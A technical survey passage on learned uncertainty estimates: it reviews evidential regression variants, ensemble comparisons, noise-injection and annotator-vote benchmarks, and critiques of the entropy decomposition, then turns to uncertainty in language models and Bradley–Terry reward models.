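To improve the fit of the mean, *Improving evidential deep learning via multi-task learning* (2021) adds a squared-error loss and caps its gradient once the error passes a threshold that depends on $\nu$ and $\alpha$. *ConfEviSurrogate* (2025), which describes a fast substitute for scientific simulations, includes a term to counter "evidence contraction", in which $\nu$ approaches zero and the network underfits. The original penalty also pushes $\nu$ toward zero.

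*Uncertainty quantification in neural network-based glucose prediction for diabetes* (2026) replaces the factor $2\nu + \alpha$ with a KL divergence between the network's distribution and a reference. The reference has the same $\gamma$ and $\nu$ as the network, $\alpha_r = 1$ and a task-dependent $\beta_r$, so the divergence depends only on the network's $\alpha$ and $\beta$ once $\beta_r$ is chosen. For a fixed $\alpha$, it is lowest at $\beta = \alpha\beta_r$. With $\alpha = 2$ and $c = 2$, choosing $\beta_r = 0.5$ favours aleatoric and epistemic variances of 1 each, while $\beta_r = 0.75$ favours an aleatoric variance of 1.5 and an epistemic variance of 0.5. This penalty avoids the drift towards zero aleatoric uncertainty, but the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty now depends on the user's choice of $\beta_r$.

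A complete prior has a similar effect. Wang (2026), in *Theoretical Study on the Evidential Learning-based Variational Autoencoder*, uses the Normal-Inverse-Gamma distribution inside an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Wang proves that a KL penalty towards a prior with all four parameters fixed selects one split for each $\gamma$, $\alpha$ and $c$. For a prior with $\gamma_0 = 0$, $\nu_0 = 1$, $\alpha_0 = 2$ and $\beta_0 = 1$, and a prediction with $\alpha = 2$ and $c = 2$, Wang's formula gives $\nu = 1$ and two equal variances at $\gamma = 0$. At $\gamma = 3$ it gives $\nu = 8.4$, so the epistemic variance drops from 1 to 0.21. The prediction further from the prior's centre gets a smaller epistemic share, although the amount of data has not changed. As Wang points out, the split contains no information beyond the other three parameters and the prior.

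*ELECTRIC* (2026), a method for reconstructing CT scans, reduces the number of free outputs instead. In one version, the network predicts the number, mean and spread of imaginary observations, and a Bayesian update of a fixed prior turns these into the four parameters. In the standard update, $n$ observations add $n$ to $\nu$ and $n/2$ to $\alpha$, so the likelihood can determine $n$ from the thickness of the tails. But thin tails reflect the noise rather than the amount of data. If the noise is Gaussian, the expected loss keeps falling as $n$ grows, whatever the size of the training set. *ELECTRIC* treats directly predicted parameters as working quantities that need validation against calibration and actual errors.

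The original loss also remains in use. *EviDep* (2026), which estimates the severity of depression, combines the 2020 likelihood and penalty unchanged.

### Comparisons with ensembles

*Evidential Deep Learning* (2023) compares evidential networks with ensembles on weather data. The regression task was to predict friction velocity (a measure of wind stress) and the flows of sensible and latent heat near the ground, using data from a Dutch research site from 2003 to 2017. The ensembles were 20 networks trained on different splits of the data, 20 networks with different random starts, and 100 dropout samples.

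The evidential networks predicted about as accurately as an ensemble of Gaussian networks, but their calibration was very sensitive to $\lambda$. The best $\lambda$ differed between the three quantities, so each needed its own network, and none of the networks reached perfect calibration. A small change in $\lambda$ could change which of the two heat flows had the higher uncertainty. By contrast, an evidential classifier for rain, snow, sleet and freezing rain needed little tuning.

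Epistemic uncertainty made up most of the total in the regression task, and the aleatoric estimates were too small for all three quantities. The epistemic estimate was highest around midday, when sunlight makes the air turbulent, which the study describes as physically sensible. But turbulence that the four recorded inputs cannot explain is aleatoric, and training with the original loss tends to produce high epistemic estimates for such noise. The estimates were still useful for ranking predictions, since discarding the most uncertain ones reduced the average error.

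Tests on molecules show that the total uncertainty can also be too small. *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) compares a single evidential network with ensembles of five. On acidity, the evidential network's nominal 90% intervals contained only 41% of outcomes, compared with 84% for the ensemble. However, the ensemble's coverage was further from 90% on the other datasets, and its average error on acidity was higher (0.692 against 0.588) because one of its five runs went badly wrong.

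In *Von Mises-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Closely Spaced Automotive Radar Targets*, Kulkarni and Reddy (2026) trained networks on simulated radar signals to count nearby vehicles and estimate their directions. They compared one evidential network with an ensemble of three networks that used von Mises noise, a counterpart of Gaussian noise for angles. Both used the same layers to extract features. The direction results come from 8,602 test samples similar to the training data.

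| Measure | Ensemble of three | Evidential network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct number of vehicles | 92.0–93.1% (single members) | 91.0% |
| Direction within 5°, one vehicle | 87% | 68% |
| Direction within 5°, two vehicles | 80% | 74% |
| Average risk, familiar signals | 9.2° | 17.9° |
| Average risk, altered signals | 37.3° | 33.5° |
| Detection of missing channels | 94.1–95.9% | 97.4–99.1% |

The ensemble was more accurate on familiar signals, while the evidential network was better at detecting damaged ones. Because the methods differ in noise model and number of networks, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of evidential training.

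The risk score is also hard to interpret. It is the square root of the squared direction errors plus the predicted variances, so a network can lower its risk by predicting smaller variances, even if they are not justified. Kulkarni and Reddy also used the score to detect missing channels, but computing it requires the true directions, which a car on the road would not have. The detection rates therefore do not show how well either network's uncertainty alone would reveal a faulty sensor.

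## Testing the estimates against measured noise

Most test sets, like most training sets, record only one outcome per input, so they show no spread to compare an aleatoric estimate with. If a network predicts a standard deviation of 5 centimetres and the reading is 3 centimetres from the predicted value, we can't tell from that single error whether 5 was right. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, suggests obtaining a ground truth by repeating the measurement or asking several annotators. A third way is to simulate the data with noise of a chosen size.

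The same introduction suggests a check that needs no extra labels. Retraining a network on the same data from different starting weights should leave its aleatoric estimates almost unchanged. If they change a lot, at least some of them are wrong. Stable estimates are weaker evidence that the network is right, because networks of the same design can share an error.

### What the usual scores miss

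Published tests mostly use three scores: the NLL, the expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) and the rank correlation. The rank correlation measures how well the estimates sort inputs from least to most noisy, so it needs a ground truth for the noise.

Suppose a test set has two equally large groups of photographs. In one group, 50% of annotators would call each animal a wolf, and in the other group, 90% would. The table shows scores for three networks.

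| Predicted chance of "wolf" in the two groups | NLL (bits) | Calibration error | Ranking by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 90% (the truth) | 0.73 | 0 | Correct |
| 70% and 70% | 0.88 | 0 | None |
| 80% and 99% | 1.00 | 19.5 points | Correct |

The calibration error does not show that the second network fails to distinguish the groups. The rank correlation depends only on the order of the estimates, so it does not show that the third network is badly overconfident. The NLL is lowest on average when a network predicts the true probabilities, but its value combines label noise with the network's error. An NLL of 0.88 bits, for example, would be the best possible if annotators split 70 to 30 on every photograph. With only one label per photograph, a tester can estimate the sum of noise and error but not how much each contributes.

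The scores also disagree in practice. Mucsányi and colleagues found that temperature scaling greatly reduced calibration error on ImageNet but was no better than an ordinary network at giving wrong predictions more uncertainty than correct ones.

### Injected noise

In *DeepUQ*, Nevin, Ćiprijanović and Nord (2024) added noise of known size to artificial data and tested whether two methods recovered that size. The methods were an ensemble of ten networks with variance heads, trained with β-NLL at $\beta = 0.5$, and evidential regression.

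The networks predicted either a point on a line, $y = mx$, or the total brightness of a simulated galaxy in an image of 32 by 32 pixels. The outputs ranged from 0 to 2. Nevin and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 to either the outputs or the inputs. Input noise has to be converted into output noise, which gives $\sigma_y = |m|\sigma_x$ for the line. For the images, the variances of the 1,024 independent pixels add up, so $\sigma_y = 32\sigma_x$.

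Both methods' noise estimates rose with the true noise, but the amounts were less accurate. Nevin and colleagues counted an experiment as a success if the average estimate differed from the true value by no more than the standard deviation of the estimates across the test set. The ensemble succeeded in 7 of 12 experiments and the evidential network in 2.

On the straight-line data, the ensemble recovered medium and high noise but slightly overestimated low noise. It succeeded in three of the six image experiments. The evidential network mostly overestimated low noise and underestimated medium and high noise. It used the width of the Student-t distribution as its aleatoric estimate, as Meinert and colleagues had proposed, but this fix evidently did not remove the errors.

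The success counts are only a rough guide to accuracy. Under the success rule, a network that output 0.051 for every input would fail when the true value is 0.05, while one whose estimates varied widely around 0.06 could pass.

Both methods did worst on images with high input noise, but the reference value for these images is probably too high. The formula $32\sigma_x$ gives the error from simply adding up the noisy pixels, which can be larger than the uncertainty that remains given the image. The simulated galaxies differ only in radius, brightness and angle, so a network can learn their shapes and average out much of the pixel noise. The reported errors suggest that this happened. The mean squared error was 0.0047 for the ensemble and 0.0042 for the evidential network, less than half the supposed noise variance of 0.01. No predictor can have an expected squared error below the aleatoric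 variance, so the true standard deviation was probably below 0.07 rather than 0.1.

The noise level in *DeepUQ* was also the same for every input, so the experiments did not test whether a network can tell noisy inputs from clean ones. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, built a broader test. They generated artificial outcomes for the inputs of 13 real tabular datasets, with four patterns of noise. Because they drew the true functions from three known families, they can compute which functions remain plausible given a training set.

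This gives a target for both uncertainties. With squared error, the aleatoric target is the noise variance averaged over the plausible functions $f$, and the epistemic target for a network that predicts $\hat f(x)$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}\left(f(x)\right) + \left(\mathbb{E}[f(x)] - \hat f(x)\right)^2 .$$

Suppose the data leave two equally plausible true means, 2 and 4, and the network predicts 5. The aleatoric target is the noise variance, which is 1 in this example. The epistemic target is the variance of the plausible means, 1, plus the squared distance between their average and the prediction, (5 − 3)² = 4, for a total of 5. An ensemble whose members all predict about 5 would estimate almost no epistemic uncertainty.

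Wizgall and colleagues compared 17 methods and found that the estimates from most of them followed the first term more closely than the whole sum, so they did not account for the methods' own bias. Two methods based on Gaussian processes came closest to the targets. One of them, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process, replaces a network's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process and limits how far the earlier layers can distort distances between inputs.

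Simulations can also cover classification. Kirchhof and colleagues tested their contrastive method on data with known ambiguity and recovered the correct distributions. The method still gave sensible results when they assumed the wrong family of distributions. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) shows a model labelled examples and descriptions of cases, then compares its estimates with the exact probabilities that generated the labels.

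### Disagreement between annotators

Nobody knows the probabilities that generate the labels of real photographs, so researchers use the votes of several people instead. The main collections are CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 votes per image, and ImageNet-ReaL, which adds votes from several annotators to ImageNet's validation images. Researchers treat the entropy of the votes on an image as its true aleatoric uncertainty.

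Votes measure how unpredictable the next annotator's answer is. This differs from how ambiguous the image is, because annotators may disagree out of ignorance. If half of them cannot tell a Welsh springer spaniel from a Blenheim spaniel, their votes will split even on a sharp photograph. In *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models*, Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2025) expect little ignorance about everyday objects like cars and aeroplanes, but they acknowledge that vote entropy mixes ignorance with ambiguity.

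Careless mistakes also create disagreement, especially when many people label each image. If every image were perfectly clear but each of 51 annotators had a 2% chance of pressing the wrong button, they would all agree on only $0.98^{51}$, or 36%, of the images. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) reports the same share of unanimous images, 36%, in CIFAR-10H. Careless mistakes cannot explain all the disagreement, because the dissenting votes concentrate on similar animals, such as cats and dogs or deer and horses. But a single dissenting vote is weak evidence that an image is ambiguous.

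Small numbers of votes hide disagreement, as they do in soft labels. If 10% of people would disagree with the majority, five annotators will still all agree 59% of the time.

These errors limit the rank correlation that any method can reach. Ties limit it as well, because a network gives different uncertainties to images that all have a vote entropy of zero. If a share $t$ of the images are unanimous and there are no other ties, even a perfect ranking has a correlation of only

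$$\sqrt{1 - t^3} .$$

This is 0.94 if half the images are unanimous and 0.70 if 80% are. For CIFAR-10H it is 0.98, so ties are a minor problem there and errors in the votes matter more.

### How closely networks match the votes

Mucsányi and colleagues carried out the broadest comparison. They reimplemented 19 methods, including dropout, deep ensembles, evidential and posterior networks, HET-XL, Kendall and Gal's noisy logits, and a plain network trained with cross-entropy. One method was too unstable for ImageNet, so they compared 18 there. All the ImageNet experiments started from the same pretrained ResNet-50. They trained each method for 50 passes through the data, tuned its settings, and reran the best settings with five random seeds.

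Methods that produce a second-order distribution can reduce it to a single uncertainty estimate in many ways, such as taking the entropy of the average prediction or measuring the disagreement between ensemble members. Mucsányi and colleagues tried 14 of these and reported the best one for each method and task, so their results may overstate how well the methods perform.

Even so, almost every method, including the plain cross-entropy network, had a rank correlation with the vote entropy between 0.37 and 0.46. The one clear exception was the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes. Its estimates did not correlate with the vote entropy, as one would hope from a measure of unfamiliarity.

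The best achievable correlation on ImageNet-ReaL is unknown, so 0.46 may be closer to the maximum than it looks. The small differences between methods are more informative than the 0.46 itself. None of the specialised noise models or second-order distributions did much better than an ordinary softmax.

The rankings did not carry over to CIFAR-10 either. On 9 of 13 tasks, the methods' rankings on the two datasets had a correlation of 0.5 or less. Two methods that did worse than the plain network at matching votes on ImageNet were among the best on CIFAR-10H.

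Two later studies used other networks and datasets of human votes. Mendes and colleagues tested six methods on CIFAR-10H, CIFAR-N and ImageNet-16H, a set of 4,800 ImageNet pictures with added noise. Singh and Pakrashi fine-tuned eight networks of three designs on CIFAR-10 and on FER+, a set of small grey face photographs for which up to ten people named the emotion shown.

| Study | Images | Votes per image | Type of correlation | Result |
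|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mucsányi and colleagues | ImageNet-ReaL | Several | Rank | 0.37–0.46 |
| Mendes and colleagues | CIFAR-10H | About 50 | Linear | 0.06–0.24 |
| Mendes and colleagues | ImageNet-16H | 4–6 | Linear | 0.02–0.35 |
| Mendes and colleagues | CIFAR-N | 4–6 | Linear | Below 0.01 |
| Singh and Pakrashi | CIFAR-10H | 51 | Rank | 0.24–0.35 |
| Singh and Pakrashi | FER+ | 3–10 | Rank | 0.41–0.55 |

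On CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-16H, Mendes and colleagues found weak but statistically significant correlations between human and model uncertainty, of 0.21 to 0.35, for five of the six methods, although they conclude that the two do not correlate. The lowest correlation on both datasets came from DEUP, which is designed to predict epistemic uncertainty and so should not match the votes closely. A linear correlation is also lower when estimates rise with the vote entropy along a curve instead of a straight line.

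The near-zero result on CIFAR-N is harder to interpret. CIFAR-N has the same kind of photographs as CIFAR-10H, so the networks alone are unlikely to explain the drop. The small number of votes may be partly responsible.

The largest improvement came from changing the labels rather than the method. When Mendes and colleagues trained an ordinary network on soft labels from some of the human votes, its correlation rose from 0.22 to 0.34 on CIFAR-10H and from 0.34 to 0.47 on ImageNet-16H. Both results beat every method they trained on single labels.

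Singh and Pakrashi found higher correlations on FER+, where each training label was the majority vote of several people, than on CIFAR-10, where it was a single annotation. They note that the way the labels were made could explain the difference. But the datasets also differ in how ambiguous their images are. The average vote entropy, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.247 for FER+ and 0.075 for CIFAR-10H. Images are easier to rank when their ambiguity varies more.

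For 50.4% of the CIFAR-10H images, all eight networks predicted the same class but the annotators disagreed at least once. This does not show that the networks were overconfident. Eight networks that estimated the true probabilities of the 60:40 photograph exactly would all predict "wolf", because each one outputs its most likely class instead of sampling from its distribution. Many of the disagreements were also slight. One dissenting vote among 51 gives an entropy of 0.04 on the same scale, and most of the contested images had an entropy well below the average of 0.075.

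A test with a confidence threshold avoids this problem. Singh and Pakrashi kept only the images on which the networks' average confidence was above 95%, which made up 84% of CIFAR-10H and 49% of FER+. The average vote entropy of these images was 0.057 on CIFAR-10H, only about a quarter lower than across all images, and 0.156 on FER+, just over a third lower. A system that sends only low-confidence images to a person would therefore classify many images that people disagree about without human review.

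### Whether the two estimates are separate

An aleatoric estimate should not rise merely because the network lacks data. Mucsányi and colleagues tested this by applying the entropy decomposition to the 12 methods with a second-order distribution. The rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic terms ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 on ImageNet and was at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12 methods on CIFAR-10.

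Some of the correlation between aleatoric and epistemic estimates is real, because ambiguous images are rarer than clear ones in ImageNet and networks have fewer of them to learn from. To bound this unavoidable part, Mucsányi and colleagues replaced the estimated aleatoric term with the entropy of the human votes and correlated it with each method's epistemic estimate. The correlation was at most 0.45 on ImageNet, far below 0.78, and they attribute the rest to the decomposition.

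This bound is less firm because errors in the votes weaken any correlation with them. For example, if vote entropy had a correlation of only 0.6 with the true ambiguity, an observed correlation of 0.45 would correspond to a true value of roughly 0.75. CIFAR-10H provides better evidence, since its 50 votes per image leave less sampling error. There, the estimated unavoidable part had a correlation of at most 0.39 with vote entropy, and the method that reached this value produced two terms that had a correlation above 0.99 with each other.

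The formula accounts for some of the overlap, because its two terms can't be negative and add up to the total entropy. If the average prediction is (0.99, 0.01), the total is 0.08 bits, so neither term can exceed 0.08. When the network is confident about most images in a dataset, both terms are therefore small for those images. Mucsányi and colleagues offer a related explanation, that both terms come from the same set of logits.

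The overlap affects how the terms perform. In the benchmark, the aleatoric term was almost always better than the epistemic term at telling corrupted images from clean ones, a task that should favour the epistemic term. The epistemic term did notably well at matching the human votes. Mildly corrupting the test images, which should raise only epistemic uncertainty, barely reduced the correlation between the terms on ImageNet.

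Mucsányi and colleagues suggest combining the entropy of the plain network with the Mahalanobis score, since the two had a correlation of only 0.15. The entropy matched human votes about as well as any other estimator, and the Mahalanobis score was the best at detecting corrupted images. But the Mahalanobis method was trained on corruptions of the same kind and strength as in the test, and it lost its lead when the corruption became one level stronger.

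*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) also computes the two uncertainties in separate parts of a network. It reports that epistemic uncertainty was higher for wrong predictions, while aleatoric uncertainty was nearly the same for right and wrong ones, and treats this as confirmation that the parts measure different things. The aleatoric result is a reason for doubt, because a good aleatoric estimate should be higher on average for wrong predictions unless the test labels are majority votes. Even a perfect predictor disagrees with about 40% of individual labels on an image whose labels split 60:40, and with almost none on a clear image.

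Detecting corrupted or unfamiliar images is only an indirect way to measure epistemic uncertainty. Wizgall and colleagues, including Mucsányi, argue that doing well at such a task doesn't show that an estimate is correct, and that even a perfect estimate might do poorly. The benchmark also used networks that had converged on a large dataset, which leaves little epistemic uncertainty to separate, so its results may apply less to small datasets.

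### Objections to the entropy decomposition

High correlations could come from poor second-order distributions, with nothing wrong in the formula. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that the formula is at fault even when the distribution is given. They list properties that any measure should have, including these three:

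1. Total and epistemic uncertainty are greatest when all probability vectors are equally plausible.
2. Both increase when the belief spreads out around the same average.
3. Epistemic uncertainty stays the same when the belief moves without changing its shape.

The decomposition lacks the first property. The epistemic term is 0.28 bits for a coin the learner knows nothing about, but 1 bit for a coin that has either two heads or two tails, even though the learner has ruled out every other kind of coin in the second case. The total is 1 bit for both because it depends only on the average prediction, so it also lacks the second property.

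The third property fails too. If the two candidate probabilities of heads are 0.4 and 0.6, the epistemic term is 0.03 bits. If they are 0 and 0.2, which are equally far apart, it is 0.11 bits.

*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) responds with measures computed separately for each class. The variance version uses the same split as for coin flips, with $\theta$ now the probability of a given class. The aleatoric part is $\mathbb{E}[\theta(1 - \theta)]$ and the epistemic part is $\mathrm{Var}(\theta)$.

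The epistemic part is now 0.01 for both pairs of candidates, so the measure satisfies the third property. It still violates the first property in the form given by Wimmer and colleagues, although *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026), which adopts this measure, states that it avoids the other violations as well. The variance is $1/12$ for the unknown coin and $1/4$ for the coin with two identical sides, so complete ignorance again does not receive the maximum value.

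No measure could do better, because the first two properties conflict. In the unknown coin example, we can replace each candidate $\theta$ with a two-headed coin with probability $\theta$, and a two-tailed coin otherwise. This spreads the belief out without changing its average, so the second property, read strictly, requires the uncertainty to rise. But under the first property, the uncertainty was already at its maximum. The first property is compatible only with a weaker version of the second, in which the uncertainty must not fall.

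Which property to give up depends on the use. The epistemic term of the entropy decomposition is the information that one more label is expected to give about the true probabilities. If a coin has either two heads or two tails, one flip settles which, but a flip gives only 0.28 bits about a coin that could have any bias. Someone choosing which input to label next would want the first coin to have the higher epistemic term, and Wimmer and colleagues note that the decomposition was introduced to machine learning for that purpose. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* describes it as still standard for choosing which inputs to label, abstaining and detecting unfamiliar inputs.

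*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, which derives each measure of uncertainty from the user's loss function, supports a similar reply. On this view, the difference between 0.03 and 0.11 bits is not a defect, because log loss penalizes an error in a probability near 0 more than an equal error near one half.

These replies do not answer the objection to the aleatoric term. The term averages the noise over every function to which the learner still gives some probability, so it changes with the learner's epistemic uncertainty. Wimmer and colleagues stress that the term is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true noise. The framework of Wizgall and colleagues takes the same kind of average, but over the functions that really are plausible given the data. The average is then well defined, but this does not make it equal to the noise.

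Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci argue in a 2025 paper that the definitions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in use contradict one another. Mucsányi and colleagues take a similar but more practical view, and recommend specifying the task, such as abstaining or predicting disagreement, and choosing an estimator for it. This works when the task is known, but a scientist who wants to know how noisy an instrument is still needs an estimate of the noise itself.

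### Sets instead of distributions

A learner that can infer only a range for the noise could report that range. Credal sets allow this, since the lowest and highest entropies in the set bound the possible noise. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sets are also better than distributions in practice. Earlier comparisons had used different networks for the two approaches, but this one built both from the same ensemble predictions. It formed the distribution by giving every ensemble member equal weight, and the set by taking the interval between the lowest and highest probability for each class.

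The study used six kinds of ensemble and Bayesian network, 14 benchmarks and three measures of epistemic uncertainty for each representation. The table shows how often each measure was higher for an unfamiliar image than for a CIFAR-10 image. The unfamiliar images showed house numbers (SVHN) or clothes (FMNIST).

| Representation | Measure | House numbers | Clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Mutual information | 76.6% | 86.4% |
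| Distribution | Label-wise variance | 76.9% | 84.7% |
| Distribution | Wasserstein distance | 81.7% | 87.3% |
| Set | Entropy range | 78.0% | 87.4% |
| Set | Generalised Hartley | 83.0% | 88.0% |
| Set | Maximum mean imprecision | 80.4% | 86.3% |

Neither representation was better overall, and measures of the same representation often differed as much as the representations themselves did. The generalised Hartley measure, which is based on the set's lower probabilities for groups of classes, was best at detecting unfamiliar images. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the members are from a central prediction, performed best overall when the network could abstain.

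The entropy range, which credal ensemble distillation also uses, came last in most of the other tests. Wang and colleagues point out that it can be the same for sets of different widths. For a coin, the entropy ranges from 0 to 1 bit whether the probability of heads lies between 0 and 0.5 or between 0 and 1, although the second set is twice as wide. The generalised Hartley measure avoids this but needs a calculation for every subset of the classes, which means 1,024 subsets for ten classes and about $10^{301}$ for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

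## Learned uncertainty in language models and reward models

A language model is a network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Pretraining minimises the NLL of the next token over a large collection of documents. As in image classification, the predicted probabilities approach the true frequencies if the data and the network are good enough. But the entropy of these probabilities is harder to interpret for text, because most questions have many acceptable answers.

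### Freedom of wording and doubt about facts

If every reply expresses exactly one answer, the entropy of the reply splits into two parts:

$$H(\text{reply}) = H(\text{answer}) + H(\text{reply} \mid \text{answer}) .$$

The second part is the freedom to word a reply in different ways. The table applies the formula to a question with one answer and a question with many answers. In each row, the replies are equally likely.

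| Question | The model's replies | Total (bits) | Answer | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Four ways of saying "Canberra" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| What is the capital of Australia? | "Canberra" and "Sydney" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Name a city in Australia. | Eight different cities | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The model that always answers Canberra has a higher entropy than the one that splits its answers between Canberra and Sydney. The third model has the highest entropy, although all its answers are right. The entropy of a single token is just as ambiguous. It is 1 bit both for a model that starts half its replies with "Canberra" and half with "It", and for one that starts half with "Canberra" and half with "Sydney".

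Conflicting sources in the pretraining data also cause uncertainty. Suppose 90% of the documents that mention Australia's capital give it as Canberra and 10% as Sydney. The NLL is lowest when the model reproduces these proportions, which have an entropy of 0.47 bits. More documents from the same sources would not change the proportions. The uncertainty is aleatoric if the model is predicting which city the next document will give, but the capital itself is not random. A model that could recognise unreliable documents from the preceding text would have less of this uncertainty.

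Pair prediction, which Johnson and colleagues tested on the digits of π, distinguishes uncertainty about wording from ignorance of the answer by training on two independent answers to the same question. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) instead uses prompts with known output distributions. It repeatedly samples outputs from each prompt's distribution and fine-tunes the model on them, computing the loss only on the outputs. For example, a prompt asking for a die roll would appear with each of the six numbers about equally often. However, few real questions have a known answer distribution.

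In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) fine-tune a language model's confidence to match how often it answers correctly from the evidence supplied, such as a patient's symptoms with or without a test result. This reduced the Brier score by up to 60% in clinical diagnosis and questions that require several facts. The method doesn't separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, since a low success rate may reflect symptoms that fit two diseases or a gap in the model's medical knowledge.

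### Fine-tuning with evidential losses

When a language model works as a classifier, it no longer chooses how to word its answer. In a multiple-choice test, only the raw outputs for the tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D" matter. Fine-tuning on a small set of such questions often makes the model overconfident. Li, Rügamer and colleagues (2025) address this in *Calibrating LLMs with Information-Theoretic Evidential Deep Learning* by converting the four outputs into evidence and then into Dirichlet concentrations.

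The original evidential penalty covers only the evidence for wrong classes. As *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) points out, the evidence for the correct class can then grow without limit. Li and colleagues restrain it with an information bottleneck, which limits how much the outputs can reveal about the input. An extra linear layer predicts a standard deviation for each raw output. During training, the method adds Gaussian noise of that size, averages the evidence over several draws, and penalises the distance between the noisy outputs and a fixed reference distribution. If the reference is a standard Gaussian, an output with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ has a penalty of

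$$\tfrac12\left(m^2 + s^2 - 1 - \log s^2\right),$$

multiplied by a small weight $\beta$. With $s = 1$, a raw output of 3 costs 4.5 nats before weighting and an output of 10 costs 50, so very large evidence becomes expensive.

The table shows the calibration error of Llama 3 8B on six sets of multiple-choice questions. The Laplace method approximates the posterior over the fine-tuned weights with a Gaussian.

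| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | Ensemble | Laplace | Original evidential | With bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-C | 19.7% | 18.2% | 18.5% | 6.5% | 2.8% |
| ARC-E | 7.2% | 3.8% | 3.3% | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| OpenBookQA | 10.5% | 10.1% | 5.3% | 8.3% | 2.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 17.3% | 16.1% | 6.6% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| SciQ | 5.7% | 5.7% | 2.5% | 11.1% | 3.9% |
| RACE | 8.0% | 7.8% | 3.6% | 6.5% | 4.5% |

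Of the nine methods tested, the bottleneck gave the lowest error on four of these datasets, and on all six with the older Llama 2 7B. On ARC-C, the model with ordinary fine-tuning answered 79.7% of the questions correctly, but its NLL was 2.25, worse than the 1.39 of a uniform guess among four options. The bottleneck reduced the NLL to 0.69. The main comparison did not include temperature scaling, which is much simpler.

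Exam questions normally have one correct option, so a model's doubt about them is almost entirely epistemic, and good calibration on them is weak evidence of good aleatoric estimates. Li and colleagues came closer to testing those estimates in a second experiment, where they randomly changed 30% of the training labels. This reduced Llama 3's accuracy on ARC-C to 57.7% with ordinary fine-tuning and 68.5% with the bottleneck, while another evidential variant reached 71.3%. But they mainly measured accuracy on clean test questions, not whether the models had learned the noise level. If the changed labels were spread evenly over the wrong options, a model that had learned the noise exactly would give the correct option a probability of 70% and would look underconfident on the clean test.

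The reported uncertainty still depends on the settings. *Advancing the Calibration-Compute Frontier of LLM Classifiers via Asymmetric Duos* (2026), which uses the method as a baseline, tunes $\beta$ separately for every combination of model and dataset. In *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning* (2023), Davies, Cerutti and colleagues found signs that the original evidential loss mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in both language models and image networks.

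### Distilling fine-tuned language models

Park and colleagues also tested Gaussian distillation on language models. In this method, one student learns the mean and covariance of an ensemble's outputs. The teacher consisted of four fine-tuned RoBERTa models, and the student was the smaller DistilRoBERTa. The three tasks were to decide whether one text implies another (RTE), whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC), and whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (WiC).

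| Model | RTE NLL | RTE calibration error | MRPC NLL | MRPC calibration error | WiC NLL | WiC calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher ensemble | 0.84 | 17.7% | 0.34 | 4.8% | 0.64 | 9.1% |
| Separate students | 0.67 | 13.1% | 0.46 | 9.8% | 0.77 | 16.7% |
| Hydra | 0.90 | 23.3% | 0.64 | 11.8% | 1.16 | 26.3% |
| Gaussian distillation | 0.67 | 9.7% | 0.45 | 10.7% | 0.77 | 16.0% |

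Gaussian distillation clearly beat Hydra but was only about as good as training a separate student for each teacher. Its accuracy on the three tasks was 67.1%, 83.1% and 66.2%, compared with the teacher's 75.1%, 87.3% and 68.0%.

The teacher on RTE and every student on WiC had a worse NLL than the 0.69 obtained by always predicting 50%. On RTE the student was better calibrated than its teacher, so it cannot have copied the teacher's uncertainty faithfully. These scores also measure only the total uncertainty, not how the student divides it.

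### Why one score per answer hides disagreement

Developers often train chatbots further with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to score answers from these comparisons, and the chatbot learns to produce answers with high scores. The standard reward model, called Bradley–Terry, gives answer $a$ a score $r_a$ and assumes that raters prefer it to answer $b$ with probability

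$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}} .$$

If 60% of raters prefer answer $a$ to another answer, the two scores should differ by 0.41. But two answers get equal scores both when no rater has a preference and when half the raters strongly prefer each.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects the raters' choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is. They show how a single score combines the preferences of different raters. Let $p(a, c)$ be the share of comparisons in which $a$ beats $c$, and suppose every pair is equally common. Without a penalty, setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives, for every answer $a$,

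$$\sum_{c \neq a} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_c)}} = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a, c) .$$

Answers with a higher average share of wins therefore get higher scores. Ranking by this average is the Borda count, a voting rule that ignores how strongly each rater prefers one answer to another.

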